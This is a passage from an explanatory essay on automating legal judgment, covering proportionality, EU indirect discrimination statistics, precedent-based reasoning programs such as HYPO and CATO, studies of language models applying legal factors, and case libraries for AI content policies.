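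A program could also use the formula to look for inconsistency between decisions. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on cannabis although it found the factual case for the ban only plausible (½). Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), the formula permits the ban only if I₁ / (4 × ½) is no greater than 1. The court must therefore have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty (2), although it did not assign a grade. If the court called a similar ban a serious interference in another case, lawyers could ask it to explain the difference.

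### Indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. The law rarely allows this, so proportionality is seldom at issue. In Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026), former employees of a start-up in Alsace accuse the company of building recruitment software to exclude women, older people and people of African origin. The company contests this. A check could search a program's instructions for such exclusions.

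Indirect discrimination is harder to find because the criterion does not mention the protected characteristic. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues give the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 centimetres, which excludes far more women than men. A claimant must first show that the criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others in a similar situation. The employer must then disprove the connection or justify the criterion. In *Bilka*, a 1986 case about a department store that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme, the EU's Court of Justice required a real business need and means that were appropriate and necessary to meet it. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but influences EU law, also requires a "reasonable relationship of proportionality" between means and aim, as *Discrimination, artificial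 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* explains.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) examined how courts decide whether there is a disadvantage, before any question of justification arises. They found that judges settle nearly every element of that decision case by case, and called this approach contextual equality.

One element is which people to count. The Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the contested rule applied to all of Germany, but figures for Bavaria were relevant to a rule that covered only Bavarian civil servants. A job that a multinational advertises online has no such obvious boundary. The relevant group could be everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only qualified applicants.

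Courts also avoid fixed thresholds. They usually ask whether a rule affects "considerably more" women or a "far greater number" of them. In the few cases with figures, the Court of Justice found an initial case of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the disadvantaged group. One of the advocates general who advise the court thought 60% would probably be quite insufficient. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for years.

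Courts also don't always make the same comparison. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not satisfy a rule. The British rule in that case allowed only people with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, and the court considered the difference too small to suggest discrimination. In other cases, it checked only whether most of the people who lost out were women.

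Wachter and colleagues show that this shortcut fails small minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees withholds a bonus from all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones, black employees make up only half of those who lost out. That is not a majority, even though none of them received the bonus and 90% of their white colleagues did.

From findings like these, Wachter and colleagues conclude that fairness under EU law cannot be automated, and arguably should not be. They argue partly that AI lacks a common-sense understanding of equality and cannot take account of local politics and society. That was a fair criticism of the statistical toolkits of 2020, but it is weaker against the language models of late 2026, which can read judgments and argue about who should be compared with whom. They also object to developers choosing thresholds by default, because the choice is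 partly political and developers have no democratic mandate to make it. This objection applies regardless of what software can do.

However, an employer, like anyone who builds an automatic check, has to choose a threshold before a court does. The argument about authority is therefore a reason to state the threshold openly, but not a reason to stop measuring. Wachter and colleagues in fact propose a standard measurement.

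### Conditional demographic disparity

Their proposal uses two shares. For women applying to a company, let D be the share of women among the people it rejects and A the share of women among the people it hires. If D is larger than A, there is demographic disparity against women. Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as the job they applied for:

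D_R = women rejected with attribute R / everyone rejected with attribute R

A_R = women hired with attribute R / everyone hired with attribute R

To get an overall figure, Wachter and colleagues average these shares across the groups and give each group a weight equal to its share of all applicants. Written as a single difference, the statistic is

CDD = Σ (n_R / n) × (D_R − A_R)

where n_R is the number of applicants with attribute R and n is the number of all applicants. Computer scientists had already used the condition as a pass/fail test. Wachter and colleagues instead report the size of the disparity and leave a court to judge what it means.

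Suppose a hiring tool handles applications for two jobs:

| | Women hired | Men hired | Women's share of those hired (A) | Women's share of those rejected (D) | D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Job 2 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| **Both jobs** | 32 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 32% | 68% | 36 points |

The figures look bad for the employer. It hired 68% of the men and 32% of the women, a gap more than four times the one in *Seymour-Smith*. If a court looked only at the rejected applicants, it would find that 68% were women, between the 60% that the advocate general thought too low and the 80% that the Court of Justice accepted.

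But the tool hired men and women at the same rate within each job, 80% for job 1 and 20% for job 2. The whole difference arises because most of the men applied for job 1, which had 80 places, and most of the women applied for job 2, which had 20. Each job had 100 applicants, so each has a weight of one half, and the conditional disparity is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the same effect with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In their sample of six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After averaging by department, they made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight difference in women's favour. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

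### Whether the job should count

Both of the employer's figures, 36 points and zero, are arithmetically correct. Which one matters in law depends on whether a court should compare women only with men who applied for the same job. That comparison seems right if job 1 is for electricians, job 2 is for accountants, and people applied for the work they had trained for. But if the employer's software read each CV and assigned the applicant to a job, the claimant is complaining partly about that assignment, and comparing applicants only within each job would hide its effect.

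*Fair Enough?* (2023) makes this point in causal terms. Sex may affect an outcome through an intermediate step, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. Conditioning on that step is appropriate if the step is legitimate. A causal analysis can show that the disparity passes through the choice of department, but not whether that is fair.

A decision of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, shows how such a step can itself be discriminatory. On 18 February 2025, the institute found that Facebook's algorithm had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women in the Netherlands, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira (*The Netherlands Institute for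 Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*), the institute held that this was prohibited indirect discrimination under Dutch equal treatment law, which draws on EU law. The institute's decisions do not bind courts.

If the women in the example applied for job 2 because a platform had shown them few advertisements for job 1, the hiring tool would still have a conditional disparity of zero, although women had lost a fair chance at the better prospect. The employer might reply that the platform was responsible. Wachter and colleagues note that the Court of Justice looks for a single source that caused the inequality and could restore equal treatment. A court would have to decide whether that source was the platform or the employer that chose to recruit through it.

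Careless or dishonest conditioning can make almost any disparity disappear. If a tool hires everyone who scores above 70, applicants with the same score always get the same result. Conditioning on the score would therefore hide the disparity even if the tool deducted 20 points from every woman. Averaging across jobs can also hide disparities, because a disparity of 10 points against women in one job would cancel out a disparity of 10 points against men in another job of equal size. But testing every subgroup separately creates false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an engineer who tested 100 subgroups that the tool treated fairly would expect to flag about five of them by chance.

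Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues largely endorse the paper's approach. They assessed both the conditional and unconditional statistics and concluded that AI-assisted decisions can be lawful, depending on the case and the legal justification. Their datasets are American, so the experiments could not show how a European court would treat any particular factor.

A sensible check would calculate the disparity with and without each condition that a lawyer considers arguable. If the disparity is small in every case, the employer has some reassurance about the tool, though not about how the employer attracted applicants. If the results differ as widely as 36 points and zero, the check should escalate the case with both figures and the reason they differ. A large disparity that remains under every reasonable condition would still not prove a breach, because the employer could try to justify it under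 the proportionality test.

European regulators already expect companies to look for disparities of this kind. In 2023 the Dutch institute decided that the dating app Breeze had good reason to suspect that its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and had to prevent this (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, 2025). Legislation may be slower to help. Germany is reforming its equal treatment act, but *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. The paper mentions a delivery company that locked a Black courier out of his work account because its identity check failed to recognise his face.

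### Proportionality in military targeting

The law of war also has a proportionality test. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In the hiring case, both sides can at least count applicants, hires and months of service, and they argue about which counts matter. A military commander can estimate civilian deaths only roughly, and military advantage has no agreed unit. Destroying a bridge might delay an enemy column by a day, or achieve nothing if the column can cross elsewhere, and a day's delay has no fixed value in lives.

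A program could calculate the ratio of expected civilian deaths to military advantage only after somebody had given the advantage a number. A commander could instead set a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each attack, which a program could check easily. But an attack below that limit would still be unlawful if its military advantage was too small to justify the expected deaths.

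## Trade secret cases and reasoning from precedent

Alexy's formula requires someone to supply grades, which judges rarely do. Common-law judges more often decide whether someone acted reasonably by comparing the dispute with precedents, earlier decisions that they must either follow or explain departing from. Since the 1980s, researchers have written programs that reason this way, many of them about American trade secret law.

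A company that sues over a stolen trade secret must show, among other things, that it tried to keep the information secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires "reasonable measures", and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted, requires "reasonable steps". *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets* (Sachdev, 2025) describes the meaning of "reasonable" as even less clear in digital settings than offline.

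### HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented their program HYPO in 1987. It had a library of 33 trade secret cases and compared them along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a dispute that can favour one side more or less strongly. One dimension was how many outsiders the company had told its secret. Another ranked security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees.

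In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. It replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, recurring kinds of fact that each favour one side. A factor is either present or absent, so a lawyer can compare two cases by comparing two lists. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) traces CATO's account of the law largely to the Restatement of Torts.

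One of the cases that researchers have represented in this way concerns a cocktail. Tony Mason owned a bar and invented the Lynchburg Lemonade, a mix of Jack Daniel's whiskey, triple sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. He told only his bartenders the recipe, forbade them to pass it on and had them mix the drink out of customers' sight, according to Kamerzel, in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*. Mason later disclosed the recipe to a sales representative of the distillery, which went on to promote the drink itself, and he sued. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) compares his case with two precedents, *Yokana* and *American Precision*:

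| Factor | Favours | *Mason* | *Yokana* | *American Precision* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | – | – |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | – | – |
| Plaintiff's former employee brought development materials along | Plaintiff | – | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | – | Yes | – |
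| Plaintiff was the only maker of the product | Plaintiff | Yes | – | – |
| Others could reverse-engineer the product | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | – | Yes |
| **Winner** | | To be decided | Defendant | Plaintiff |

The programs first look for the closest precedents. One precedent is closer than another only if it shares with the new case every factor that the other shares, and at least one more. *American Precision* is closer to Mason's case than *Yokana* is, because it shares two factors with Mason's case, including the only one that *Yokana* shares. A precedent that shared three factors with the new case would not be closer than one that shared two others.

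The programs then construct an argument, a counter-argument and a reply. If the distillery begins, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The distillery cites *Yokana*, in which others could also reverse-engineer the product and the defendant won.
2. Mason distinguishes *Yokana*, which means that he declines to follow it because of a relevant difference. The plaintiff there had revealed the secret to outsiders. Mason had not, and he had also taken security measures. He then cites *American Precision* as a closer case, which the plaintiff won even though others could reverse-engineer the product.
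3. The distillery distinguishes *American Precision*. A former employee in that case had brought the plaintiff's materials along, whereas Mason himself had disclosed his recipe in negotiations.

Some differences between cases do not help the party who points them out. Mason would gain nothing by noting that a former employee had brought materials along in *Yokana*, because that fact favoured the plaintiff in that case, who still lost. In the actual case, the jury found for Mason but awarded him only one dollar.

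CATO also helped students judge how much a distinction mattered by linking factors to broader concerns in a hierarchy. Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent where the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but the defendant in the new case signed nothing. The new plaintiff can downplay this difference if it kept its documents locked away, since locks and agreements both protect secrets. The new defendant can emphasise the difference if nothing else in the case amounts to a promise of confidentiality.

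Later programs represented such connections as an argument graph, which links each claim to the arguments for and against it. Grabmair's VJAP system (2016) built one for each trade secret case, modeled the values behind the law, and predicted who would win. A reader can trace a prediction through the graph back to particular facts, which is not possible with a network trained only on case outcomes.

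### When a precedent forces a result

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides, but an automated check has to return a verdict. The philosopher John Horty gave two formal accounts of when a precedent settles a new case. In his result model, it does so if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning. The condition is

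F₁ ⊆ F₂ and A₂ ⊆ A₁

where ⊆ means "is included in". F₁ and A₁ are the factors for and against the winning side in the precedent, and F₂ and A₂ are the factors for and against the same side in the new case. The new case must therefore contain every factor that favoured the winner, and no factor against the winner that the precedent lacked.

Neither precedent settles Mason's case under this condition. *American Precision* does not require a ruling for Mason, because in his case no former employee brought materials along and he disclosed the recipe in negotiations. *Yokana* does not require a ruling for the distillery, because Mason had not told outsiders and had several factors in his favour that the plaintiff in *Yokana* lacked.

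Horty's reason model also uses the court's rationale, the reason that justifies its decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines this reason as a set of factors for the winner that the judge considered sufficient against all the factors on the other side. If R is that set, the precedent establishes the priority

R > A₁

and the condition for forcing a result becomes R ⊆ F₂ and A₂ ⊆ A₁. R can be much smaller than F₁, so a precedent can bind cases that lack some of the winner's original factors. The two models agree if the court relied on every factor in the winner's favour.

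Suppose a court held a chatbot operator careless. The operator knew of complaints about false answers and had nobody reviewing the answers, although it had tested the bot before launch. The first two facts favour the claimant and the third favours the operator. Suppose too that the court gave the known complaints as its reason. The models treat three later cases as follows:

| Later case | Result model | Reason model |
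|---|---|---|
| The same facts, and the users were vulnerable | Careless | Careless |
| The same facts, but the operator quickly repaired the fault | Open | Open |
| Known complaints and earlier testing, but no evidence about human review | Open | Careless |

In the first case, vulnerable users only strengthen the claimant's side, so the precedent requires the same result. In the second, the quick repair is a factor for the operator that the earlier court did not weigh, so the operator can distinguish the precedent. The third case lacks one of the claimant's original factors. This matters in the result model but not in the reason model, because the earlier court treated the known complaints as enough to outweigh the testing.

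The reason model also limits how a court may depart from a precedent. In the second case, the court may find for the operator, but it cannot hold that testing alone outweighed the complaints and the lack of review. The first court ranked known complaints above testing, and a further factor for the claimant cannot weaken the claimant's side, so the second court must rely at least partly on the repair. If it holds that the repair was sufficient by itself, its decision will also protect a later operator who repaired a fault quickly but never tested the bot. Under the result model, the decision would not protect that operator, who did no testing.

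### What the models take for granted

Both models start from a list of factors, and the choice of factors may decide the case. In the third example, nobody knew whether a person had reviewed the answers. If someone had, an analyst might record the review as a new factor for the operator, and the precedent would no longer force the result. Another analyst might only remove the factor "no human review", and the reason model would still find the operator careless. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) includes this kind of challenge in its argument templates, such as the question of whether a factor is really present. The factors also contain open terms. A court may need to decide whether a company "knew" of a complaint that sat unread in an inbox, or whether a repair after nine days was quick.

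Factors also don't record how strongly they apply in a case. If analysts recorded only "complaints known" in both cases, a precedent about an operator that ignored 30,000 complaints would bind one that ignored three. HYPO's dimensions could keep the number, but somebody would still have to decide how many complaints it takes to favour the claimant. Each factor in these models also has to favour the same side in every case. Testing usually helps an operator, but if a test revealed the fault before launch and the operator ignored it, the test would probably count against the operator.

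When an analyst adds a new factor to the catalogue, such as whether users were vulnerable, the records of old cases may not mention it because nobody thought to ask at the time. A program would treat the factor as absent, although some of the users may have been vulnerable. The analyst would have to reread the old decisions, and some of them would not contain the answer. Open texture therefore affects the list of factors as well as the wording of the duty.

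Precedents can also contradict each other. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, the plaintiff won the first case but lost the second, although the second had more factors for the plaintiff and fewer against. A third case can resemble both, so one precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the other a win for the defendant. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the deciding court and the order of decisions to the model. Lawyers use this information to resolve such conflicts, for example when a higher court has overruled an earlier decision.

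A library of cases will usually leave far more questions open than it settles. CATO had 13 factors favouring each side, which allows about 67 million combinations, but only 148 cases. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* explains that where no precedent settles an issue and no single factor is decisive by its nature, judges must choose which side's factors to prefer. That choice involves weighing values, much like the balancing stage of proportionality. Courts have still made few decisions about careless chatbots, which is one reason some developers write their own case libraries.

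Leaving a case open can be useful if the check then escalates it to a person. When Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley compared several programs on 184 trade secret cases, a version of HYPO gave no answer in 50 of them but predicted 93.3% of the rest correctly. That version predicted outcomes from similar cases, without requiring a precedent to force the result. The figure also probably overstates how accurate a compliance check would be. Researchers take factors from written decisions, in which a judge has already selected the facts that support the result, whereas an auditor of a live chatbot has to find the relevant facts in logs and emails.

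Finally, both models rest on the assumption that courts must follow precedent. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) notes that lawyers in civil-law systems also argue from past cases, even where courts need not follow them. In such a system, a verdict of "careless" would mean only that the claimant had a strong argument. The same can be true in common-law countries. For example, the tribunal that decided *Moffatt* ranks below British Columbia's courts and cannot bind them, so a check built on its decision would rest on persuasive authority.

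### Language models and factors

Experts had to code every case for HYPO and CATO by hand. Ashley now calls such knowledge-based models "passé" because language models can work directly from text. But he argues that the old argument templates can still guide how language models are prompted. He and his colleagues have tested separately whether language models can identify factors, distinguish cases and write arguments.

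In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn raw court opinions into lists of factors with definitions. With a little human involvement, the lists predicted outcomes moderately well, though not as well as factors defined by experts. Held and Habernal (2025) studied a related task and reported the finding in their title, *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*.

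In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's factors inside three small open models. They gave the models thousands of short invented passages, 6,992 of which expressed a factor, and used a simple classifier to detect each factor from the models' internal activations. The classifier scored at least 0.998 for all 26 factors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect, so the activations may reflect little more than the wording.

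CATO has separate factors for a product that others could reverse-engineer and one that the defendant actually did reverse-engineer. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single predictor of both factors. Adding more features improved the predictions, but Zhang and Ashley still recommend testing with passages that have similar wording and different legal facts. They have not yet tried the method on full judicial opinions, where facts are disputed and several factors occur together.

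For distinguishing cases, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, removed the reading problem by giving six models cases already coded as factors. Each test item paired a new case with a precedent, with four factors in each, and there were 253 items for each of three tasks:

| Task | Five reasoning models | One model without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List every distinction | 100% | 100% |
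| Say whether a given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed | 65–92% | 30% |
| List every distinction that can be emphasised but not downplayed | 11–34% | 0% |

The scoring was strict, because one missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. The models tested were also from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. But a conventional program produced the answer key by applying the formal rules without error, so even as models improve, a developer does not need one to compare facts that someone has already coded. Coding the facts is the difficult part to automate, and the program started with facts that were already coded.

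The reasoning models generally wrote more before a wrong answer than before a right one. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. An operator should therefore not treat a long explanation as a sign of care, and could try using unusual length as one signal for escalation.

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues had eight models write the three-step exchange of argument, counter-argument and reply. Each of the 90 invented test items contained a new case and two precedents. In the 60 items where an argument was possible, the models rarely invented factors but left many out. In the standard version of the task, they used between 42% and 85% of those available. In the other 30 items, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models had instructions to say so and stop.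 GPT-4o did this 87% of the time, but three models never did. A DeepSeek model noted in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, but then wrongly claimed there were some.

This last failure would be serious in a compliance check, because a person should review any case that resembles no precedent. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) tried to correct it by adding a second agent that compares each draft with the listed factors and can instruct the first to stop. Across four models, this arrangement abstained more reliably, invented fewer factors and used more of the real ones than simpler set-ups. Where the factors in each case are already labelled, a short program could also check whether two cases share any.

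A model may cite a precedent accurately even if the precedent had no influence on its verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) asked six fairly small models what courts had held, and tested whether altering the cited precedent changed their answers. The answer changed in 0% to 22% of usable cases, depending on the model. Each model had at most 24 usable cases, and an unchanged answer is not always a mistake, because other facts may support it. But a compliance officer who reads "careless, following the earlier chatbot case" cannot assume that the model would have answered differently without that case.

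## Case libraries for AI content policies

Courts have decided few negligence cases involving chatbots, but the companies that run chatbots and social networks make decisions about content every day. Their content policies set out what users may post or what a model may answer, in vague terms such as "harmful" or "toxic". Companies often respond to disputes by writing longer policies. Some researchers have instead tried to guide people and models with examples that have already been decided, much as common-law courts use precedent.

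### A case repository for legal advice

A team at the University of Washington proposed one of the first libraries of this kind, with funding from OpenAI. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from 33 "seed cases", which are legal questions that a user might ask an AI system. Many came from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The game has millions of American players, and the owner sells user data and runs advertisements.

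In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five kinds of response to each question: a warning that it broke the content policy, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer citing facts, and a follow-up question. They then discussed which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operated, whether children played and whether advertisers also collected data. Feng and colleagues called such facts key dimensions. These dimensions are similar to CATO's factors, but they don't have to favour one side.

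GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases, changing one dimension at a time. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collected no data, collected data separately, or collected data and shared it with the company. In the last stage, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was, without giving reasons, and correct any badly written cases. The paper set out this process but did not test whether the library improved a model's answers.

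### Precedents compared with written rules

Two members of the team ran such a test on content moderation. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposed a method in which a program first retrieves the 15 past decisions closest to the new case. It measures closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved decision as a precedent or as inapplicable. The program adopts the most common outcome among the chosen precedents and uses the closest precedent to break any tie.

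For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written guidelines. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as a particular group of people would. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done in the first task, or the group's average rating in the second.

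| Community or group | Gain for people (percentage points) | Gain for the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets of them | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but the human results for Reddit rest on only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. The precedents also gave the method an advantage, because they came from the same moderators or raters as the correct answers. The method may therefore have reproduced a group's habits, including its mistakes. If a company built a library from its own past compliance decisions, high agreement would show that the company was consistent, but not that it was obeying the law.

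After reviewing the precedents, participants also gave their own verdicts. In the four groups with significant gains, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules, and accuracy improved significantly only when the chosen precedents determined the outcome. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed, and free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because that community is more tolerant of ambiguous posts.

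### Later systems and AutoLaw

Other researchers soon used cases for different purposes. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had users discuss and vote on concrete cases while drafting a policy together, which helped them find out whether they disagreed about the policy's wording or about the right outcome. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes training models to reason from cases when applying safety principles, and reports fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

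*AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025) uses scenarios written by a language model as case law, instead of decided cases. The model starts from five Singapore regulations, on subjects such as parking, smoking and conduct on trains, and lists the acts that each one forbids. It then writes a scenario for each act and revises it until the violation is subtle enough for another model to miss.

AutoLaw decides new cases with a jury of language models, each assigned the role of judge, lawyer or prosecutor. For every generated scenario, a stronger model scores the candidates' answers and selects the best jurors. For a new case, AutoLaw finds the most similar scenario, shows that scenario to the jurors chosen for it, and takes a majority vote. Juries of five caught 85% to 90% of the violations in one set of test scenarios, compared with 67% to 78% for five jurors picked at random. They caught at least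 97% in real incidents from Singapore newspapers, but these were easier to judge, and some reports even mentioned that officers had issued a fine.

These figures measure the share of violations that the jury caught. They don't measure false alarms, so a jury that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. The design may even encourage false alarms, because AutoLaw selects jurors using scenarios that all contain a violation and then shows them an example where the answer is "yes".

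### Sunstein, Dworkin and the choice of similarities

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo supports using cases to guide AI but thinks they are not enough on their own. Caputo points out that a model instructed to be "just" has to take the word's meaning from its training data, and its makers cannot easily predict the result. Decided cases make the meaning more definite because they show how people applied the word to particular facts, context that a written principle leaves out.

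Caputo draws on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who regards analogy as the characteristic method of legal reasoning. Sunstein argues that people who disagree about justice in general can often agree on the outcome of a case and on a narrow reason for it. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why. A case library can record that agreement, whereas people writing a general principle might first have to settle the underlying dispute.

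But any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Sunstein accepts that a judge needs criteria for deciding which similarities matter, and that analogy cannot supply them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that they come from values. On his account, a judge discards any interpretation that doesn't fit past decisions, then chooses from the rest the one that shows the law in its morally best light. Dworkin used the example of courtesy. Contrary practices, such as removing a hat or keeping it on, can be courteous in different settings, so a newcomer to an unfamiliar setting can't rely on a list of courteous acts and has to understand the value behind them.

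Sunstein replies that broad principles constrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation on public welfare grounds. Holmes cited analogies, but in Sunstein's view he never tested that broad principle against narrower ones that could also explain the cases he cited. Caputo concludes that each method needs the other, because principles identify which similarities matter and cases show what the principles require.

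The Washington team asked experts which similarities mattered. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, objects that this excludes everyone else's view of what is relevant. He would let the public choose the principles, have a model generate cases that test them, and ask people to decide those cases and explain their decisions. That seems a good way to write a content policy. It suits a legal duty less well, because legislation and court rulings already establish that certain facts count, and lawyers are better placed to identify them. The result would also depend on which facts the model varied.

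### Two complaints about hot water

Retrieval by text similarity still needs such criteria, even though the program simply finds the nearest text. A pair of refund requests from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The paper paraphrases nine public policies on refunds, warranties and claims. Under its version of Airbnb's policy, a guest can claim if an advertised amenity does not work, but not for a minor inconvenience or a problem the guest caused.

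In the first request, the hot water in a rented flat runs out after about ten minutes of showering because the tank is small. The second describes the same stay, but the hot water runs out because the guests left the tap running for an hour. A search would probably return the second as an excellent match for the first because the texts are nearly identical, even though the first is a close call and the second clearly fails. The difference in cause decides whether the guest has a claim.

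Text similarity therefore does not solve Sunstein's problem. An embedding applies a standard of likeness drawn from general patterns in language, but nobody has justified that standard for the duty in question. Chen and Zhang leave the problem to their second step, deciding whether a retrieved case applies. Yet they told the model only that a past decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the past one, which left the choice of which similarities mattered to the model.

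A designer can improve the search by choosing some of the relevant features in advance. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, that may stir up hostility between men and women. The system extracts each post's topic, main claim, type of expression and most suspicious phrases before computing an embedding. In a test on 2,000 posts, it caught 85.2% of the unsafe ones, compared with 64.6% when it used the raw text. The result supports Sunstein, because the improvement depended on people deciding what to extract. If a duty depended on something outside those categories, such as who had used up the hot water, the search could still go wrong.

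Even a well-chosen precedent may affect a model in unexpected ways. Without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the first hot-water request in three of six trials. Yao and colleagues then added three similar requests that deserved refusal as precedents. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in none of six trials when the precedents were recorded as refused, and every time when they were recorded as approved. Across 65 close calls, switching the recorded outcomes from refusal to approval raised its approval rate by 39 percentage points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models tested also followed the recorded outcomes, but the largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not.

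The facts of past cases affected the models' decisions even when the outcomes were removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests, by 13 to 41 points, after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved refusal. Contrast may explain this, since ten minutes of hot water looks tolerable next to a stay with none. In law, granting the stronger claim would not be a reason to refuse the weaker one. The formal tests for when a precedent binds would leave the weaker claim open.

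Retrieved cases with correct outcomes even made the two largest models, Opus and Sol, agree less often with human annotators, by 20 and 15 points respectively. The requests were close calls, chosen because DeepSeek had decided them both ways, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary cases. But a library matters most in close cases, so its builders should test whether it helps with them before relying on it.

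### Designing a library for a legal duty

A case library for a legal duty needs stricter rules about who may add decisions than one for a content policy, where the company has the final word. Lu and colleagues built a system in which each of up to 16 retrieved cases counts as one vote on the outcome, and they warn that many near-identical entries can outweigh the others. In a legal library, ten routine approvals by a company's own staff could outweigh a court ruling, and the company could create favourable precedents by repeatedly approving its own conduct. The library should therefore record who made each decision. Rulings by courts and regulators should take priority, and staff decisions should count only as provisional guidance.

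A case library should also store the reasons for each decision and use them to decide later cases. Lu and colleagues keep a rationale with each case for auditors to read, but it has no effect on the vote. Under Horty's reason model, the rationale determines which later cases a decision binds, so a program that ignores it may apply a ruling too widely or too narrowly.

Overruling a case is easier with an editable library than with a trained model, because staff can change an entry without retraining anything. Lu and colleagues tested this with a policy revision that changed the correct label for 20% of posts. They measured average recall, which is the share of posts in each category that a system identifies correctly, averaged across categories. After they updated the library, the system's recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Expert moderators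 still had to determine which posts fell under the new exceptions.

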